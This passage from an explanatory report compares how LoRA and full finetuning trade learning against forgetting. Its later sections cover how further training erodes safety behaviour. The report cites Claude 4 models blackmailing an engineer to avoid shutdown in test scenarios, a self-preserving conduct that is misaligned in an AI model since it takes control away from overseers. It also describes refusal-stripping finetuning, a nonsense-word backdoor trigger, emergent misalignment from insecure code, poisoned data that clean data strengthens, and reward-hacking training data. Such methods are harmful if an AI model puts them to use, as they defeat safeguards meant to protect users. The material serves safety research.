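On code, the fully finetuned model learned the most and forgot by far the most. A higher LoRA rank increased both learning and forgetting. On mathematics, the fully finetuned model learned much more than any LoRA model and retained its old skills about as well as the rank-256 model. Mathematical web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, so the distribution shift was milder than with code.

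After training on code, LoRA's advantage in retaining old skills is smaller when the models compared have learned equally much. Full finetuning on 4 billion tokens reached 0.218 on HumanEval, about the same as LoRA at rank 256 after 20 billion. The fully finetuned model then scored 0.599 on old skills, so LoRA's advantage was 1.8 points instead of 7.2, and LoRA needed five times as much text. For mathematics, full finetuning on 4 billion tokens beat rank 256 on 16 billion, both on the new skill (0.224 versus 0.203) and on old skills (0.629 versus 0.620).

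LoRA's strongest result came from supervised finetuning on programming questions and answers. After four passes through the data, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.498 on HumanEval and 0.631 on old skills. Full finetuning needed eight passes to reach 0.497 on HumanEval, and by then its score on old skills had fallen to 0.446. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, did not reduce forgetting in this test. On mathematics questions, full finetuning again had the better balance between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

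Whether LoRA forgot less also depended on the length of training. Biderman and colleagues finetuned the model on Tülu 2, a varied mixture of conversations and other tasks. The fully finetuned model kept slightly more of its old skills than the LoRA models after two passes through the data (0.660 against 0.649 to 0.653), but less than any of them after six (0.621 against 0.629 to 0.657).

To find out why LoRA learned less, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" examined how full finetuning changed the weights during continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90 percent of that change would have required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people normally use with LoRA. This does not prove that learning code requires such a high rank. Some of the change could be random noise, which also has a high rank, and there could be a low-rank solution that full finetuning did not find.

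### Full finetuning at a lower learning rate

The comparison shows each method at only one learning rate per task. This is a weakness because a lower rate makes full finetuning learn less and forget less, just as LoRA does. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore trained models at several rates, saved checkpoints and plotted each method's learning-forgetting frontier.

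They finetuned Llama 2 7B on the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues had used, with four learning rates for full finetuning and four higher ones for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They ran a similar comparison on a version of GPT-2 with about 123 million weights that they had pretrained themselves. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully finetuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. In the GPT-2 tests, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting.

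The two studies are compatible. When Liu and colleagues compared each method only at the learning rate that was best for learning mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had reported. At lower learning rates, full finetuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. A developer who chooses the learning rate only for performance on the new task will therefore find that LoRA forgets less, partly because it learns less than full finetuning.

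The newer result does not settle the question for code, because the LoRA settings Liu and colleagues list are all for mathematics. Biderman and colleagues had also found that full finetuning balanced learning and forgetting better in mathematics. In their learning-rate tests on programming questions, full finetuning learned best at a rate five times the best rate for mathematics. A lower rate might have avoided much of the forgetting, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

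Liu and colleagues also studied only supervised finetuning. Biderman and colleagues' mathematics questions contain about 103 million tokens, compared with 20 billion in the continued pretraining runs. A low learning rate may limit what full finetuning learns more in such a long run than in a short one.

### Using the same optimizer as in pretraining

Liu and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer also affects forgetting. They pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon, then finetuned both with each optimizer on mathematics, code and general instructions. In all six combinations of model and data, finetuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better balance between learning and forgetting. Models finetuned with plain gradient descent learned reasonably well but forgot much more. Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, also did better with full finetuning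 when the optimizer was AdamW rather than Muon.

To explain this, they start from the curvature approximation described earlier and simplify it for a single layer:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here ΔW is the change to the layer's weights, x is the layer's input when the model reads old text, and ‖ΔW x‖ is the length of the resulting change in the layer's output. An update does little harm if it barely changes the layer's outputs on old text.

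For any single output, the change is at most

(largest change to any weight) × (sum of the sizes of the inputs)

A weight update can change an output by at most the largest weight change times the sum of the input's absolute values. Adam moves most weights by similar amounts, which keeps the largest change small. Pretraining with Adam also tends to produce sparse inputs, with a few large values and many near zero, which keeps the sum small. For example, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 2. If no weight changes by more than 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.01 for the first input and 0.02 for the second.

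Muon makes all directions of a matrix update about equally strong, and models pretrained with it have less sparse inputs, which Adam's kind of update suits less well. According to this theory, LoRA generally fails to reach the best balance because a product of two small matrices can't take the form that suits the model. The proof depends on four simplifying assumptions, including one about the inputs that Liu and colleagues concede may be somewhat strong.

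Several developers now pretrain their largest models with Muon, so updating those models with AdamW may cause avoidable forgetting. But Liu and colleagues tested Muon-pretrained models only at the size of GPT-2. Matching the optimizer also doesn't guarantee a better overall result. The GPT-2 model trained with Muon throughout started with a lower loss than the AdamW one but ended with a slightly worse balance after finetuning on mathematics.

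### Was one learning rate fair to LoRA?

Marek and colleagues also tried LoRA in the mathematics test described earlier, with the 205-million-weight model. The LoRA model learned less than the fully finetuned one and forgot more. This is one of the few comparisons on raw text, but the researchers used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, and they had chosen it to keep forgetting low.

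That learning rate was probably far too low for LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar ratio for instruction data. A test at that low rate is therefore weak evidence of how much LoRA could have learned.

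A low learning rate normally reduces forgetting, so it does not explain the additional forgetting. One possible cause is a longer run, because training continued until the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise, and a model that learns slowly may take many more steps to reach that point. Marek and colleagues do not examine this possibility or state the rank. Their result does support their narrower conclusion that a method which learns less does not necessarily forget less.

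The same tenfold ratio casts doubt on Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining runs. On code, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both LoRA and full finetuning, and on mathematics they gave LoRA four times the rate of full finetuning. LoRA forgot much less than full finetuning on code, but barely less on mathematics. The difference between the two kinds of text may explain this, but a higher rate on code would probably have made the LoRA models learn more and forget more.

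### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as fast as full finetuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples when the learning rate was tuned for each method. The adapter had to cover all layers, especially the feed-forward layers. When only the attention layers were adapted, the model learned less, even with the same number of trained weights. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on image-reading models, training the attention layers caused the least forgetting, so leaving out the feed-forward layers may protect old skills but limit how well the model learns new ones.

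When the data exceeded what the adapter could store, LoRA's loss still improved, but more slowly than with full finetuning, and lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 million weights. If each stores 2 bits, the adapter can hold 1.4 billion bits. The loss on typical training text is around 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token, so by this rough estimate the adapter could memorize about 1.4 billion tokens. The real limit is higher because learning the general patterns in a text takes less capacity than memorizing it.

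Biderman and colleagues' results fit this estimate only loosely. On code, full finetuning's lead over the rank-256 model on HumanEval grew from 0.029 after 1 billion tokens to 0.059 after 4 billion, then narrowed to 0.039 after 20 billion. Reinforcement learning provides far less information, only about one bit per attempt at a task, in the form of a reward. LoRA matched full finetuning there even at rank 1.

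*LoRA Without Regret* covers learning but not forgetting. However, if LoRA can learn as much per step as full finetuning on small datasets, there is less reason to expect it to forget less at the learning rate where it learns best.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models can perform equally well on a new task even though training changed their weights in very different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these changes using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

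W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, the layer measures how much of its input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the strength σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few have the largest effect.

After full finetuning, the strongest directions nearly coincided with those of the base model, but after LoRA, some of them resembled none of the original directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions. They compute the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each of the ten strongest directions in an updated matrix and every original direction. A direction counts as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold.

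They found intruder dimensions in Llama 2 models trained with LoRA at ranks up to 256, including models that Biderman and colleagues had released. A model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had no intruder dimensions and closely resembled a fully finetuned model.

Across RoBERTa runs at different learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with the loss on pretraining text (rank correlation 0.97). In Llama 2 the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates the LoRA models forgot more than the fully finetuned one.

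To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W_edited = W′ − (1 − λ) σ u vᵀ

Here σ, u and v belong to the intruder. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. For a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1 percent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of LoRA's forgetting, and that accuracy on the new task hardly depends on keeping them at full strength.

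The scaling constant α, which many developers set to twice the rank, also affects forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed it at 8 instead, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions and the models forgot more. Accuracy on the new task was the same, so testing only that task would not reveal the extra forgetting.

At ordinary settings, the LoRA models still forgot less than the fully finetuned ones. This was true even of RoBERTa models that were equally accurate on the new task, so LoRA's advantage is not always due to learning less. But the comparison did not include the best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting that full finetuning can reach across learning rates, which Liu and colleagues later found to be decisive in mathematics.

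### One task after another

Intruders can accumulate when a model goes through several updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the model's weights before starting a new one for the next task. The LoRA models initially matched the fully finetuned model on the first task, but they lost their earlier skills faster, especially at low ranks. Each task had added its own intruders. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of combining them.

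*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, an older model similar to RoBERTa. Over a sequence of language tasks, full finetuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But the fully finetuned model still ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5 percent against 59.5, so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks much less well and had little to forget. LoRA had no such advantage in Shuttleworth's experiment, where both methods learned the first task equally well.

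Another possible reason for conflicting results is how far the network has already adapted to its old task. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives equations for a small network that learns two tasks in turn. LoRA reduces forgetting if the switch comes before individual units have specialized in the first task. After that, LoRA reuses the specialized units for the second task, and the network forgets as much as with full finetuning. A pretrained language model has presumably specialized a great deal, but it is unknown whether the result holds for networks that large.

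### Newer versions of LoRA

Researchers have proposed many improvements to LoRA, some of which aim to preserve old knowledge. Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six methods in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tuning the learning rate for each. DoRA learns the length and direction of each row of weights separately. PiSSA trains the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA trains the weakest. OFT and HRA multiply the matrix by something close to a rotation, which is meant to preserve its structure. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after finetuning on 20,000 programming examples. Forgetting is measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, and scores on the two code tests are percentages.

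| Method | Forgetting in nats | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 31.7 | 50.8 |
| LoRA | 0.011 | 37.0 | 54.8 |
| DoRA | 0.014 | 37.8 | 56.1 |
| HRA | 0.015 | 35.6 | 55.6 |
| MiLoRA | 0.023 | 37.8 | 54.1 |
| OFT | 0.025 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| PiSSA | 0.043 | 40.5 | 53.9 |

Ordinary LoRA forgot the least here, though PiSSA and OFT scored higher on HumanEval+. Across all the experiments, which also covered mathematics and image generation, LoRA forgot the least in nine of twelve settings. It forgot the most in one, which used a small adapter on Qwen and a high learning rate selected by tuning. Methods designed to preserve the structure of the weights had no consistent advantage. The study's main comparison includes no fully finetuned models, so it ranks the parameter-efficient methods only against each other.

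Many earlier rankings of parameter-efficient methods may be unreliable. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduce such methods. Only seven clearly showed that the researchers had tried at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main competitor, and had chosen among them using separate validation data.

They then tried to locate the forgetting by restoring some of the original directions in each updated matrix. Restoring the strongest ones reduced forgetting the most for all six methods, which fits PiSSA's poor retention, since PiSSA trains exactly those directions. For LoRA, restoring them lowered accuracy in mathematics by about 1 point on Qwen but by 27 on Llama. Shuttleworth and colleagues' edit lowered accuracy much less, probably because it weakened a single new direction in each matrix, whereas restoring the strongest directions undid every change to them.

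### Recent tests on raw text

Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA suits instruction finetuning but not continued pretraining. Two tests from 2026 suggest that it can work for smaller updates. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) used LoRA to update Gemma 3 1B with newer text. When the LoRA rank was high enough, the model answered questions about the news as well as one whose weights were all trained.

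LoRA saved memory in that test but no time, because each step still runs the text through the whole frozen model. Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full finetuning with standard software and equal batch sizes. The theoretical saving of a third of the computation therefore may not make a run faster.

*MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 on blog posts. The LoRA-type methods kept a score of 57 to 58 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while full finetuning caused significantly more forgetting. A longer run on a 300-page history book caused little forgetting, possibly because the training text was in German and the test was in English. The paper's new LoRA variant, MiCA, learned the most in these experiments.

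Both updates were probably small enough for an adapter to hold. Biderman and colleagues' runs remain the best evidence on training with billions of tokens in a new field, and in those runs models learned more from the same text with full finetuning than with LoRA at any rank tried.

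## What happens to a model's safety training and character when it is trained further?

Most of the forgetting described so far concerns knowledge and skills, but a chat model has also learned to refuse some requests, indicate when it lacks the information to answer, keep to a certain tone and stop when its answer is complete. It learned these behaviors from examples and rewards near the end of its training. They depend on the same weights as everything else, so an update can damage them as it can damage the model's English.

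Raw text contains almost nothing that would reinforce a model's safety training or character. A court ruling doesn't show an assistant declining a user's request, so the loss on court rulings doesn't rise when the model stops refusing. Some web text may even weaken the earlier training, because a forum question about picking a lock is more likely to be followed by an explanation than by a polite refusal.

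Developers can avoid much of this by continuing a model's pretraining before they train it as an assistant. Li and Lee (2024) observed in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* that many nevertheless continue pretraining a finished chat model.

### Continuing to pretrain a chat model

Li and Lee trained the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, at a constant learning rate of 0.00003. Meta had already trained this version as an assistant with supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The table compares the new model with the chat model it started from and with the original Llama 2, which had no assistant training. All figures are percentages.

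| Measure | Original Llama 2 | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output for Chinese prompts | 79.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, English prompts | 84.3 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6 | 10.3 | 55.2 |
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Common sense in English (HellaSwag) | 78.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
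| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Toxic output, English prompts | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Toxic output, Chinese prompts | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 |

The model's knowledge hardly changed, but its behaviour did. On the English truthfulness test, it lost 4.4 of the 5.6 points that assistant training had added. It also started to repeat itself. For example, when asked in Chinese about Mexico City, it wrote several times that the city had a long history and rich cultural resources.

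Toxic output rose only for Chinese prompts, and it stayed far below the level of the original Llama 2. Some of this rise may not be forgetting. The chat model had answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English, so its good behaviour may never have extended to writing in Chinese. The versions that wrote more Chinese also tended to produce more toxic text. The Chinese figures are less certain because the toxicity classifier came from an English benchmark. Neither the change in response language nor the classifier explains the drop in English truthfulness.

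Results from newer models suggest that a well-run update does less harm, at least to knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that their developer had trained further on code or mathematics. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the update and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was low to moderate (they call 10 to 20 percent moderate), and larger models forgot less.

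Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that the updated models followed instructions less closely. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might add a block of code to its answer. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the models still had the knowledge, but it was harder to get at. This partly confirms Li and Lee's finding about output format. However, the study updated models that had no assistant training, and its benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't show how well refusals survive further training.

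### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

The best-known evidence on refusals comes from supervised finetuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same Llama 2 chat model on three public sets of ordinary instructions and answers. The sets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain only text, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Training made one pass through each set, using the officially recommended settings for Llama 2.

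The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Model | Finetuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
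| Llama 2 chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training on helpfulness may have worked against it. The second explanation is plausible because datasets like these consist almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils, which could teach a model to comply with everything. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, as one would expect if larger changes to the weights did the damage. More passes through the data did not always weaken refusals further.

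A developer who checks training data only for harmful content would miss this risk. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the assistant introduces itself as an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocent requests. None contained anything toxic, and OpenAI's moderation system flagged none of them. After ten training passes through them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to 87.3 percent of the harmful instructions.

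Both of these models date from 2023. More recently, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary, secure code and found that it still gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to everyday questions. That is reassuring about the model's general character, but they did not test whether it still refused harmful requests. It therefore remains an open question whether current models lose refusals as easily as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

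### When a new behaviour spreads

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when someone asks for it. Further training on a bad behaviour in one narrow setting can also make a model behave badly in many others, even when the user asks for nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They finetuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell to 47.4 percent.

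Forgetting does not explain this well, because the models showed no such effects when trained on ordinary code in a control experiment. The usual explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and assistant training makes one of them the default. Secretly insecure code fits a malicious assistant better than a helpful one, so the easiest way for the model to predict such code may be to become more like the malicious character in general.

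A second control supports this account. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. An assistant could write this code without bad intentions, and the models trained on these examples behaved normally in the original tests.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control had hidden part of the problem. When they worded everyday questions to resemble the training requests, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or otherwise harmful. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The researchers suggest that a model can learn either a character that appears only in certain contexts or one that replaces its usual character everywhere.

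### Clean data can hide the problem

Mixing old text into further training protects a model's knowledge, so mixing in examples of good assistant behavior might protect its behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by finetuning models on the insecure code combined with helpful conversations written by GPT-4.1. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

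| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | GPT-4o | under 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
| 20 percent | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 percent | 31.2 percent |
| 90 percent | GPT-4o | under 0.4 percent | 25.0 percent |
| 90 percent | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 percent | 43.3 percent |

Even models trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code looked safe when asked the plain questions. The good conversations had taught them when to behave well, but they still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the code. A topic can also trigger the bad behaviour. GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which all the fish dishes, 20 percent of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

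Clean data can also make a hidden behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on these lists. Earlier work had found that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote the data.

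Here the fresh copy did not pick up the trait and never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary Qwen had written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72.0 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect, so the extra training alone does not explain it.

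Clarke and colleagues explain this by an ambiguity in the original lists, where the number task and the name Michael always occur together. Either could account for the German trait. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up most of each example. The trait then stays invisible in conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears in conversation with Michael:

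L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples, those that carry the trait, and C is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constants a and b describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

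The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on answers that cheat a grading scheme, each paired with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that instruction in the prompt, 6.7 percent of the trained model's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When clean answers made up 80 percent of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. With an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4 percent.

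Replay may still be useful despite these results. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and general instruction data produced no German answers. The experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly trained with LoRA, and data poisoned for the purpose. Still, they show that developers cannot establish that a dataset is safe by training a model on that dataset alone. Developers need to test a model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of it.

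### Training that improves conduct

Further training can also make a model behave better, even when the training text looks nothing like the situations where the behavior matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

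Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a gap in the safety training. Most of that training consisted of conversations, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems from its pretraining text, including science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

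One remedy was a form of continued pretraining. Researchers took a model without assistant training and trained it on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They also trained it on stories in which AI systems behave well. Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A short round of supervised finetuning on general conversations then taught the model to respond as an assistant. With a large and carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

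The other experiments used supervised finetuning on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 percent |
| The same kind, with better reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3 percent |
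| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1 percent |

In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

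The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on near-copies of the test reduced misalignment on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

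The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmless behaviour, so it was a mild test. Kutasov and colleagues did not continue pretraining on unrelated text such as court rulings, and it is unknown whether the improvements would survive that.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* also reports that teaching models their specification improves how later alignment training generalizes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design further training to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

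But in December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He leads Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models. Some of Kutasov's results support this view. After the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still had this gap. The successes show that conduct can generalize well from the right data, but they are weaker evidence that it usually does, because researchers tried many datasets and could measure success only on failures they already knew about.

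### Protecting safety behaviour during an update

The most thorough defence is to repeat the assistant training after the update. Dubiński and colleagues tested a small version of this on GPT-4o, training it first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. More conversations led to fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000, the rate was close to zero for plain questions and 0.41 percent with the Python format. When they mixed the two kinds of data instead, the rate was 22 percent or more, although the amounts of data differed.

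Repeating the training in full requires the original examples and reward systems, which outside developers rarely have. They can instead build a substitute set of conversations. Dubiński and colleagues did this by taking users' questions from a public dataset and having GPT-4.1 answer them. Such a set may restore ordinary helpfulness without covering every kind of request the model used to refuse.

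Mixing safety examples into the new training data takes fewer resources but protects less. Qi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, which raised the share of responses with the most harmful rating from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent. When they added harmful requests paired with refusals, the share was 21.8 percent with 250 examples, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000. They note that the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that imitating a few refusals may not replace that training.

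Safety examples can also mislead a developer if someone has tampered with the data. In another test, Qi and colleagues finetuned a model on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended in the same three nonsense words. The model then gave the most harmful kind of response to 4.2 percent of harmful requests without those words and 63.3 percent of requests with them.

A third option is to limit how much the weights can change. Li and Lee repeated their Chinese training with parts of the model frozen, with LoRA on some of the attention weights, and with (IA)³, which only rescales some of the numbers passing through each layer.

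| Weights trained | Chinese output for Chinese prompts | Repeated sequences, Chinese prompts | Truthfulness, English | Toxic output, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 1.0 | 10.3 | 44.6 | 0.22 |
| All | 83.5 | 55.2 | 40.2 | 5.74 |
| All except the first ten layers | 89.2 | 59.9 | 41.7 | 7.12 |
| All except attention | 58.5 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 3.15 |
| LoRA, same learning rate | 28.9 | 24.4 | 43.6 | 0.79 |
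| LoRA, ten times the rate | 90.9 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 7.97 |
| (IA)³, ten times the rate | 4.1 | 14.3 | 43.0 | 0.11 |

The versions that kept their good behaviour in Chinese were mostly those that had hardly started to write Chinese. As with knowledge, a training method can appear to protect a model because the model has learned less. At the higher learning rate, LoRA led to more Chinese output than training all the weights, but also to more repetition and toxic text. It kept about half of the truthfulness that full training lost. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test barely changed in any version, so the study cannot show which method best balances learning and safety.

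A penalty on changes to the model's predictions may work better than freezing weights. Marek and colleagues used one to protect a chat model's general knowledge while it learned Verilog, and a developer could apply the same penalty to conversations that include refusals. Their tests covered only knowledge, so the penalty's effect on safety behaviour is unknown. Developers can also try to restore the assistant behaviour afterwards by arithmetic on the weights, which is one of the methods for undoing an update.

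## How can one find out what an update changed?

Developers can easily check whether an update did what they intended, because they know which tests to run. Side effects are harder to find because they could affect any of the model's abilities. A sensible audit starts with quick tests of known abilities and then searches for changes that nobody anticipated. It compares the updated model with the base model, because a weakness in the updated model may predate the update.

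### Loss on old text

The easiest test is to measure the loss of the original and updated models on the same held-out text from each old domain. It requires no questions or graders, and it gives a separate figure for each domain, such as news, code or Korean. The auditor should set this text aside before training so that none of it enters the replay data. Counting the tokens that the new text lacks, as described earlier, can suggest which domains to include.

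A model can forget a single fact with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose a 1,000-token article gives the year of a treaty in one token, and the update lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.01, so that the model has practically lost the date. The loss on that token rises by ln 90 = 4.5 nats, but the average loss over the article rises by only 0.0045 nats. Listing the tokens whose loss rose most would reveal some of these cases, but it would reveal little about whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests.

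### Counting lost answers

Test scores can hide losses too. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions before and after an update:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 |

Accuracy is 70 percent before and after the update, but the model has lost 80 correct answers and gained 80 others. A new fact about chemistry doesn't help a user who needed a fact about law that the model has forgotten. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the original and updated models question by question.

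Some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. To correct for this, they calculate

forgetting = F − (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

where F is the share of questions answered correctly before and wrongly after, a and b are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. A model that guesses among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong. The 300 wrong answers before the update therefore suggest about 100 lucky ones. Since the updated model gets 30 percent of all questions wrong, the formula expects 30 of the lucky answers to turn wrong. That leaves 50 forgotten answers, or about 8 percent of the 600 that the model really knew. The same correction reduces the gains to 50.

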